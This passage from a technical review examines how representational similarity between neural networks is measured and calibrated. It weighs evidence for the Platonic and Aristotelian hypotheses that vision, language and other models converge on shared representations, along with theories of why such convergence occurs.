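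Differences that small mean very little. The 45 pairs all come from the same ten networks, so they aren't independent, and even 45 independent pairs would need a correlation of about 0.29 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The scores are also unstable, with RSA scoring 0.24 on VGG11 but −0.35 on VGG19, a deeper version of the same design. Khandait and Gerken found that layers spread through the network worked best for predicting accuracy, and the deepest layers for predicting outputs. They report the scores for those choices, an advantage that a measure restricted to one layer does not have.

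Accuracy is a crude standard. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time have the same accuracy even if they fail on entirely different inputs. Outputs are a better standard, but they don't show how a network computes them. Because function and representation can vary independently, a measure could describe representations perfectly and still do badly on ReSi.

### Telling model families apart

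Similarity measures can also be tested against how the networks were made, instead of against their behaviour. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 image models, all trained on the same dataset, and groups them into families by architecture and training method. It scores how well each measure separates the families using d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.4 and the spread is 0.1, d′ is 4.

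| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression from one model to the other | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | 1.55 |
| Singular vector canonical correlation | 1.02 |

Measures that map one model onto another separate model families less well as the map becomes more flexible. Wu and colleagues suggest that geometry and single-unit tuning are specific to a family, while the information a linear decoder can extract is more widely shared. They leave open whether this reflects a common strategy, the shared task or a weakness of the flexible measures.

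A high d′ shows that a measure picks up traces of how a model was built and trained, which may have little to do with how the model recognises a dog. The families themselves are also open to question. When Wu and colleagues fused all the measures into one similarity network and clustered it, most of the self-supervised models (trained without labels) grouped together regardless of architecture. The fused version had a d′ of 11.84, but fusion strengthens links that several measures agree on, which sharpens any groups already there.

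The choice of measure can also decide which model looks most like a brain. Suppose recordings from a brain form the original square, one model forms the rectangle, and another forms the square turned by 45 degrees. The turned square is the better match by Procrustes distance, but the rectangle is closer if we match units one to one. Wu and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which measures disagreed about networks in a similar way. Soft matching distinguished architectures, whereas RSA and CKA often confused them but were better at telling trained networks from untrained ones.

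Rankings may also be less informative than they look. Conwell and colleagues found that different architectures match brain recordings about equally well. Lampinen and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that simple features, which almost any training would produce, could dominate all the scores.

### Comparing algorithms

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the computation instead. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a network uses for a task. They call a description of that algorithm an interpretation, and any network that carries out the algorithm an implementation of that interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

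Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence by sampling.

1. For each network, find the parts that drive its behaviour on the task (its circuit).
2. Make variants of the network by changing only the other parts. These variants should still use the same algorithm.
3. Check whether the first network's representation is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the second network, then do the same starting from the second network.
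4. Repeat many times. If a network is closer to its own variant only half the time, the score, called congruity, is 1. If it is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

They tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, even though all the networks were at least 96% accurate. Because the researchers know the mechanism of each network, this test provides evidence that ReSi's behavioural tests cannot.

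They also tried it on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

Sun and Toneva's method still relies on representational similarity, because step 3 measures distance by how well a linear map can turn one representation into the other. It should therefore treat the square and the rectangle as the same, but it may still miss hard features with little variance. A raw CKA of 0.8 is difficult to interpret, but congruity provides a standard of comparison by testing whether two networks differ more than versions of the same network do.

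That standard depends on how much the variants differ from the original. If they differ greatly, a network with another algorithm may look just as close to the original, and congruity will be too high. If they barely differ, two networks with the same algorithm may look distinct. Sun and Toneva's theoretical bounds reflect part of this problem, since representational similarity is weaker evidence of equivalence when implementations of one algorithm can lie far apart. The method also requires knowing each network's circuit in advance. Other researchers had already found the circuits for the language models, and finding them is much of the work of explaining how a network does a task.

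## What has been found to converge across networks

Separately trained networks might become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (such as images or text). The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and sufficiently capable networks would infer the same reality from either.

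### The original evidence

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They measured mKNN, the average share of an input's 10 nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher mKNN scores with vision models. Huh and colleagues also tried CKA, but found only a weak trend.

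The scores were low. Koepke and colleagues give an mKNN of 0.135 between DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and a language model with 3 billion parameters. An image and its caption therefore shared on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The case for convergence rests on the upward trend in scores, which could continue towards 1 or level off far below it.

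### How network size inflates scores

Larger networks can also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons, the width and number of layers.

The square and the rectangle from the first section show why a score needs a baseline. Their linear CKA is 0.86 when we pair the corners correctly. Of the 24 possible pairings, eight score 0.86, eight score 0.69 and eight score 0.17. The average is 0.57, so a random pairing can look like a fairly good match.

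Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for this average:

average CKA over all pairings = √(PR × PR′) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and PR and PR′ are the participation ratios of the two centred tables of inner products. A participation ratio measures how many directions a network's activity is spread over. For the square and the rectangle, the ratios are 2 and 1.47, which again gives 0.57. Wider layers can spread their activity over more directions, so their CKA with an unrelated network tends to be higher. In the models Huh and colleagues used, the width ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For mKNN, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

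The number of layers matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. With more pairs to choose from, the best score will usually be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs.

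1. Compute the score as usual, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle in all its layers, and compute the best score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold c that 95% of the scores, including the original one, do not exceed.
4. Replace the original score s by (s − c)/(1 − c), or by 0 if s does not exceed c.

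With a threshold of 0.10, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.22, and a perfect score stays at 1. The square and the rectangle get a calibrated score of 0, because a third of all pairings score as well as the correct one. Choosing the best layers again after each shuffle is essential, because when Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, deeper networks still had inflated scores.

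### Which trends survive calibration

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. They correlated each measure's scores with the language models' ranking by performance.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
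| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in mKNN remained, while the trends in CKA and Procrustes distance became much weaker. However, with so few language models, correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are too uncertain to show whether there is a trend.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that uses only close neighbours but still depends on how far away they are, and found no alignment after calibration. They concluded that networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis therefore claims convergence only in local neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks can have the same neighbours without having the same geometry.

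Video models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA with language models did not rise with model size, but mKNN did, only for the two largest sizes of video model.

### Shared links with different lengths

mKNN differs from CKA in two ways: it uses only each input's nearest neighbours rather than all the inputs, and it ignores how far away those neighbours are. Either difference could explain why only one trend survived. You et al. tried to determine which one does, using skeleton overlap, which compares the links of two minimum spanning trees, and the distance-aware versions of both measures.

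You et al. used the same 1,024 image–text samples, paired each of 17 vision models with each of 12 language models (204 pairs), and calibrated every score with 500 shuffles. All pairs scored above chance on both mKNN and skeleton overlap. Both scores generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968. They concluded that networks converge in their global structure as well as in their local neighbourhoods.

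This conclusion is doubtful because a spanning tree consists largely of links between nearest neighbours. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees had in common. The overlap among the remaining links was above chance in nearly all pairs, but they could not establish that it grows with model size.

You et al. then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. The table shows how much of the original alignment remained as they tightened the tolerance τ.

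| Tolerance τ | mKNN | Skeleton overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Most of this drop follows from the definition, because a smaller τ lowers the weight of every shared link whose lengths differ. The percentages alone are therefore not evidence against convergence.

The change in the trend with model size is better evidence. You et al. calculated the rank correlation between size and alignment within each family of models, then averaged the correlations across families. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not change a rank correlation, so the general fall in scores cannot by itself explain a weaker trend.

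| Trend with the size of | Measure | No length requirement | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | mKNN | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Skeleton overlap | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | mKNN | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Skeleton overlap | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

To test these declines, they reassigned the sizes within each family in every possible way and recalculated the trends. After correcting for four tests, all four declines between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001 were larger than chance would readily explain.

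The strictest setting is the least informative, though. Less than 0.3% of the original alignment remains, so the scores depend on the few links whose lengths happen to match almost perfectly. Calibration also creates ties by setting scores at or below the threshold to zero. Both effects would weaken a trend even if larger networks did agree better on distances. At τ = 0.1, where more than a third of the alignment remains, the trend with language-model size is already much weaker, but the trend with vision-model size has changed little. The evidence that networks fail to converge on distances as they grow is therefore stronger for language models than for vision models.

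You et al. also report that nearly all pairs remained significantly above chance at τ = 0.01. This does not show that their distances agree, because shuffling the inputs removes most of the shared neighbours as well as any agreement in length. A pair with many shared neighbours would score higher than the shuffled versions even if the lengths were unrelated.

The pattern was similar when they replaced Euclidean distances with an estimate of intrinsic distance, based on how the activations vary around each input. At τ = 0.01, 3.2% of the alignment remained for mKNN and 3.0% for skeleton overlap. They tried only one such estimate, but the result suggests that straight-line distances do not fully explain the disagreement. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

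One network's distances might also be a consistently stretched version of the other's, as with the four points on a line in the section on neighbourhoods. The distances would then have the same order but different sizes. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that predict one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any increasing curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. Vision and language models therefore differ in the order of many distances as well as in their sizes.

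### More inputs, closer neighbours

The neighbours of an input also depend on which other inputs the researcher includes. With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may share little with the input beyond a broad category. With millions of inputs, there are much closer matches. Koepke and colleagues explain that a vision model's nearest neighbours for a photograph of a car might then be cars in the same pose, while a language model's nearest neighbours for the caption might be cars of the same make in any pose. These two sets of neighbours would not overlap, although both are reasonable.

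Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 and the same language model, searching for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. They removed near-duplicates from the larger collections because near-duplicates would have made agreement too easy.

| Number of possible neighbours | mKNN, k = 1 | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million here. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would match at every level of detail, so beating chance is not enough to show convergence. When they scaled k to always cover the nearest 1% of the collection, the score remained stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within each category differently.

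Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances in a larger collection. In their own experiment, they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 while keeping k at 10. Median mKNN in vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling. It fell by about 14% per doubling in pairs of vision models, and hardly at all in pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed. Networks can therefore agree on very close neighbours, and the steep fall between vision and language models reflects a real lack of fine-grained agreement.

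The upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported is also less secure than it was. Koepke and colleagues found that it was much weaker when they searched among a million images and captions. In the original setting, it levelled off for more recent language models. (Their April 2026 abstract went further, stating that the trend "does not hold for newer models".)

An image can have many good captions, and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues found that allowing several valid matches per item lowered mKNN. But *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) reports that averaging the representations of several images and several captions of the same concept strengthens alignment. These findings are compatible if vision and language models agree mainly on concepts, because averaging removes the details that distinguish one image of a dog from another.

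### What each hypothesis claims

Shi and colleagues compare these positions by ranking forms of agreement. One form is stronger than another if any two networks that agree in the first way must also agree in the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest, followed by agreement on distances up to a common scale, which a linear CKA of 1 requires, and then agreement on the order of all distances. The order determines both the nearest neighbours and the spanning tree, but in general neither determines the other.

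In these terms, the claims are as follows.

- **Platonic hypothesis.** Increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation. In the idealised case that Huh and colleagues analysed, the networks agree on all distances.
- **Aristotelian hypothesis.** Networks converge on which inputs are near one another, but need not agree on how near they are.
- **Structure over geometry.** Networks converge on their nearest neighbours and on the links of their spanning trees, but much less on the lengths of those links.
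- **Coarse structure only.** Image and text models agree on broad categories, and their neighbours overlap substantially only when k covers a large enough share of the inputs.

Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest form of agreement but supported it with neighbour overlap, one of the weakest forms. The other three claims are largely compatible, because two networks can share many of their nearest 1% of neighbours but few of their very closest ones.

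Shi and colleagues hypothesize that the full set of agreement tests two networks pass describes what they share, and that conflicting conclusions come from applying different tests. This is close to a definition, but it is a useful reminder to say which test a claim of convergence refers to. The hypothesis also covers training, and why it leads networks to pass some tests and not others.

### Is global convergence ruled out?

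The case for the Aristotelian hypothesis depends partly on the fact that the trend in CKA disappears. Shi and colleagues attribute this disappearance to how the calibration treats layers. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match.

Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.30 with some vision model and a threshold of 0.10, which gives it a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.36, but one of its other layers spreads its activity over many directions and raises the threshold to 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.20, so it looks less aligned than the small one. It would have scored 0.29 with a threshold of 0.10, which might suit its best layer.

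Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and the best CKA over all layers, averaged over vision models.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through each network or at its end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes in this comparison, too few for a trend to be statistically significant, so the results weaken the argument against global convergence but do not show that it occurs.

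The trend in mKNN may also depend on how activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models, then scaled each representation to the same length. With these steps, the trend in similarity to vision models as BLOOMZ models get larger was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, using layers halfway through the BLOOMZ models and subtracting the average chance score. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. One reason to clip is that a few very large activations can dominate distances. But whether larger BLOOMZ models look more or less like vision models can then depend on clipping, a choice unrelated to local or global structure.

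### State-space models and transformers

Comparing images with text changes both the data and the kind of network. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared two kinds of language model, transformers and state-space models. They paired Pythia with Mamba and Falcon with FalconMamba because the models in each pair split text into the same tokens. They took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

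The overall geometry differed greatly. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a large share of the variance, whereas the state-space models spread their activity much more evenly. The attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different tokens, seem to be responsible for this difference. In Jamba2, which has both attention and Mamba layers, the dominant direction strengthened after each attention layer and weakened over the Mamba layers that followed.

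Even so, Pythia and Mamba had high mKNN at matching depths (k = 10, 10,000 tokens). Pythia reached this level of agreement after about 4% of its training, well before its overall geometry settled. The dominant direction also did not make facts easier to decode. Simple decoders restricted to the same number of directions recovered facts about equally well from both architectures, and removing the strongest directions had a similar effect on both.

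Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also used CKA, after whitening both models' activations so that the dominant direction would not determine the result. Similarity was low on general text but much higher among sentences about a single relation, such as countries and their capitals. The models may arrange related facts in the same way, but part of the difference could come from chance if there were fewer sentences per relation than samples of general text. CKA rises by chance when there are few inputs relative to the number of directions, and whitening spreads activity over more directions. Shuffling the pairings would help check for this effect.

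These results fit the Aristotelian hypothesis better than the Platonic one, but one would also expect them from an easier comparison. Two language models that receive the same tokens start with much more in common than a language model and a vision model do.

### Models of brain recordings

An experiment with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, gave nearly the opposite pattern. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 EEG models from five families, using recordings of six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. It measured each model's quality by how well a simple decoder could recover standard features of the EEG signal from the model's activations.

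Waehner and colleagues found that better EEG models were more similar to EEG models from other families, on both mKNN and CKA. Similarity to language models given descriptions of the same scenes rose with EEG model quality on CKA but showed no consistent trend on mKNN. The results for vision models were weaker and less consistent. The researchers suggest that simple sensory features might determine which moments of EEG are close neighbours, while the overall geometry reflects some of the meaning, but they did not test this explanation.

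Waehner and colleagues also had to change the calibration. Consecutive moments of a recording resemble each other, as do consecutive moments of a television episode, so two unrelated series can look aligned only because both change slowly. Ordinary shuffling destroys this smoothness and makes the chance level too low, so they instead shifted one whole series in time relative to the other. In one comparison with DINOv2, raw mKNN rose with the size of the EEG model, but the chance level rose at about the same rate.

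This result suggests that the contrast between local and global measures may depend on the data. It comes from only 14 models and one television series, so it is not strong evidence against the Aristotelian hypothesis.

### Convergence of dynamics

These studies compare activations for matched inputs and do not test whether networks converge on the same rule for moving from one state to the next. Waehner and colleagues use the order of events only to set the chance level. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz leave out the internal state that Mamba carries from one token to the next, although a comparison of dynamics would naturally start with that state.

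The closest evidence on whether dynamics become more alike as networks become more capable comes from small recurrent networks. Ostrow and colleagues found DSA distances near zero among 240 flip-flop networks, but these had all learned the same simple task, so the result does not settle the question. The weak link that Guilhot and colleagues found between DSA distance and differences in accuracy is more relevant.

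Testing for dynamical convergence would require networks that vary widely in ability and a new way to estimate the similarity expected by chance. DSA does not pair the inputs of two networks, so shuffling the pairing would leave its score unchanged. Researchers could instead shuffle the order of the states in time or use untrained networks for comparison.

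## Explanations of convergence and what similarity scores leave open

Separately trained networks often represent the same inputs as close together. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across models among the phenomena that need explaining. Researchers have proposed that the similarity might come from the demands of the tasks, the size of the networks, a bias toward simple solutions, the mathematics of the training objective, or the data and design that networks share.

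### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give three arguments, each about a different part of training. Training searches a class of functions for one that has low loss on the data, often with an added penalty for complexity.

- **More tasks.** Every training example and every objective rules out some representations. A representation that works for ten tasks also works for any five of them, so the set that works for all ten can't be larger and is usually smaller. Huh and colleagues add that common objectives already combine many tasks, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of any text.
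- **More capacity.** Suppose a best representation exists for a given objective. Two small networks may be unable to produce it and may approximate it in different ways, whereas two large ones are more likely to reach it. This assumes enough data and successful optimisation. Networks with different objectives will converge only if those objectives have similar optima.
- **Simplicity.** A large network can compute the same outputs in many ways, so capacity alone could make networks less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, even without an explicit penalty, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

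The argument that training on more tasks makes representations converge has a gap, because a set of solutions can shrink without its members becoming more alike. In Braun and colleagues' two-layer linear networks, the second layer can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer, no matter how many outputs we add. More tasks alone would therefore never determine the distances between inputs in the hidden layer. A preference for simple solutions could make these distances agree across networks, but only if different architectures have similar simplest solutions.

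Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations, as measured by mKNN. This fits the argument from tasks, but these models may also be larger and have seen more data. They also found that the representations of CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, became less similar to those of language models after further training to classify images. The narrower task might explain the drop, but so might the lack of captions in the further training.

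Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks, since a specialised system may find efficient shortcuts. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also treats task diversity as the main cause of convergence, and gives conditions under which learning diverse tasks recovers the data's underlying structure. But it argues that a limited energy budget could make networks more alike by removing activity that the tasks do not need.

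### What the training objective determines

Identifiability theory concerns how much an objective determines the representation. If all the networks that reach the optimum have the same representation up to, say, a rotation, the objective explains why they agree.

Huh and colleagues make this kind of argument for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs.

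1. The world is a sequence of distinct events. Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and each image or sentence belongs to exactly one event.
2. The network uses the inner product of two observations' activations to judge whether they occurred close together.
3. At the optimum, the inner product for observations a and b is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.
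4. Images and sentences correspond one to one with events, so they occur together with the same probabilities. The vision network and the language network therefore have the same inner products, up to a constant.

For example, if a and b each occur with probability 1/4 and occur together with probability 1/8, which is twice the 1/16 expected by chance, their PMI is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The constant cancels when we calculate distances from the inner products. If the argument is right, the two networks should therefore agree on every distance, with a linear CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of zero. Actual vision and language models are far from this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only if images and sentences carry the same information, and that a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image.

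Other objectives determine the representation less precisely. A language model typically scores each possible next word y by the inner product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is its last hidden layer for the text x and g(y) is a vector of weights for the word. If we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by the transpose of A's inverse, all the scores stay the same, so the optimum can determine f only up to an invertible linear map. For networks of the same width, it does determine f up to such a map if the word vectors vary in enough directions, because we can then solve for f(x) from the word probabilities. In the contrastive case, f appears on both sides of the inner product, so only rotations and reflections leave the scores unchanged.

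This difference affects which scores count as evidence. An invertible linear map turns the original square into the rectangle, so both could be optimal hidden layers for the same language-modelling objective, even though their RSA score is only 0.65. Linear maps can also change which inputs are neighbours. For example, if three inputs lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), the second is nearest to the first, but doubling the first coordinate makes the third nearest. A theorem that holds up to linear maps therefore does not imply equal distances or shared neighbours, so a low mKNN would not refute it.

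### Contravariance theory

Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from scaling.

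Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that the task uses must be strongly aligned at the earlier one. To see why, suppose one network has the original square, another has the square turned by 45 degrees, and both then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

| Input | Original square after ReLU | Turned square after ReLU |
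|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| C | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, a rotation aligned the two networks perfectly. After it, the second network gives A and D the same activations, so no linear map can recover the first network's activations from the second's. If the networks' next layers are linearly related, their units can't have been rotated relative to each other in this way.

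Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by the smallest number of units, m, whose nonlinearity a layer must use to solve it. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task requires 400 of a layer's 500 units, at least 80% must have a counterpart.

This theorem assumes that the networks are linearly related at two layers. A second theorem, called zippering, assumes this only at the final layer. If each layer is minimal, meaning roughly that none of its units are redundant, a linear relation at the final layer implies one at the layer before, and so on back through the network. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

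With approximate alignment, the guarantee weakens quickly. The lower bound on the fraction of matching units is

1 − e² × ∏L² / ((1 − θ)² × d)

where e is the error at the final layer, θ is the required accuracy of each match, and each L limits how much the error can grow at one step backwards. Suppose L is 2 at every step, d is 500 and θ is 0.9. To guarantee that 90% of units match one layer back, e must be below about 0.35. Ten layers back, it must be below about 0.0007.

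Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is likely inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. This conclusion applies to minimal solutions, but ordinary networks often have far more units than they need. Yamins and Nayebi say future work must test both minimality and whether learning leads networks towards the exceptional cases.

Even if every unit has a match, RSA and CKA can be low, because these measures depend on how many copies of each unit a network has. If we give the square four copies of its first unit, its distances become those of the rectangle. RSA with the original square falls to 0.65, although the individual units have not changed. Yamins and Nayebi describe ways to remove such redundancy before comparing networks.

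### Shared inputs and architecture

A simpler explanation is that networks resemble one another because they process similar data with similar layers. Even an untrained layer can preserve much of the geometry of its inputs, and layers of the same kind may distort that geometry in the same way. Early in training, networks may also learn the same broad statistics of the data. If this explanation is right, networks can resemble one another before they perform well, and the resemblance depends on the inputs used to compare them.

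*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation depends on the inputs as well as the trained model. Some convergence between networks could also result from researchers making similar choices. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to imitate human performance and favour designs that suit existing hardware.

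### One score, several causes

A similarity score compares two sets of activations but does not show how they arose. Suppose the inputs form the square. Two untrained networks that only rotate their inputs will have hidden activations that also form a square. The same is true of two of Braun and colleagues' linear networks that have learned to reproduce the inputs and to be as robust as possible to noise in their weights. Linear CKA is 1 for both pairs. The agreement between the untrained networks comes from the inputs and the architecture, while the agreement between the trained ones depends on the task and the pressure for robustness.

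A trend with model size has the same problem, because larger models usually also have more training data and perform more tasks. To separate the causes, a researcher has to change one while holding the others fixed.

| Explanation | What should increase agreement | What kind of match it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Adding tasks to networks of the same size | Not specified |
| More capacity | Enlarging networks with the same data and objective | Whatever the optimum determines |
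| Simplicity | Penalising complicated solutions more strongly | Not specified |
| Contravariance theory | Making the task require more of the units | Unit by unit, for units the task uses |
| Identifiability | Getting closer to the optimum | Up to rotations or linear maps, depending on the objective |
| Shared inputs and architecture | Using more similar data and layers | Not specified |

Several of these explanations can also jointly account for convergence. For example, an objective might determine the representation up to a linear map, while a preference for small weights selects one of the representations that remain.

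### Alignment during training

If networks agree because they have found the same solution, their agreement should grow as they approach it. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this on pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), the researchers measured how well a rotation could align the two networks' layers.

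Most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy stopped improving. The earliest layers were well aligned before training, and training sometimes reduced their alignment slightly. In Pythia language models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion training tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models continued to improve up to 300 billion.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics drive convergence, rather than the final solution to the task. The clearest evidence is that early layers agree before training, which cannot be a result of learning. The Pythia results are also evidence against the idea that better performance alone makes networks more alike.

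The evidence from the first epoch is weaker, because a single epoch of ImageNet, one of their two image datasets, already trains both networks on the same task with over a million labelled photographs. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained without labels, so labels are not necessary for it, but these networks still shared a training objective. Training two networks on the same images with different labels would better separate the effect of the inputs from that of the task.

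The measure could also miss later convergence if, as Lampinen and colleagues found, the easy features that networks usually learn first dominate the score. Two networks could then learn the same difficult features with little effect on the score. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their measures may miss gradual changes. In a shorter version of the paper, they write that the early alignment "suggests" these causes, which seems to describe the evidence more fairly than "indicates", the word they use in the longer version.

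They also compared three kinds of map for aligning the networks. General linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, so the networks agreed more closely than identifiability up to linear maps requires. However, a general linear map has more parameters to fit, so overfitting may have lowered its score on the held-out images.

Matching units one to one gave lower scores, but these usually fell further when Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one of the networks. In ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, for example, scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. Some individual units therefore have counterparts in the other network, as contravariance theory predicts.

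Vision transformers did not show this effect, and rotating their activations made no significant difference. This need not contradict Yamins and Nayebi, who expect units to match inside a transformer's attention and feedforward branches, but not in the residual stream. The activations Kapoor and colleagues compared probably came from the residual stream. Comparing units inside the branches would test the prediction better.

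Kapoor and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with inverted colours. The networks' early layers aligned with each other about as well as on ordinary photographs, but their deeper layers aligned less well. The deeper layers aligned better on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately.

The divergence on altered images weakens the case that these classifiers share a general model of reality, since such a model should cover a sketch of a dog as well as a photograph of one. It is less of a problem for contravariance theory, which applies only to inputs that belong to the task. But the altered images were both unfamiliar and harder to classify, so the results do not show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty made the networks diverge. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis also concerns larger models with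 broader training than these classifiers.

### Harder tasks and similar dynamics

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed the task directly in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks to remember pulses, compare two signals separated by a delay, generate sine waves or track a position from its velocity. They made the tasks harder by adding channels for the network to handle at once. In the comparison task, they also tried lengthening the delay and asking for the size of the difference between the signals as well as its sign.

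For each setting, they trained 50 networks with different random seeds to a similar level of performance. They then used DSA to compare the networks' dynamics, and compared their recurrent weights after reordering the units to give the best match. They measured differences in behaviour by how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those in training.

| What they increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
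|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
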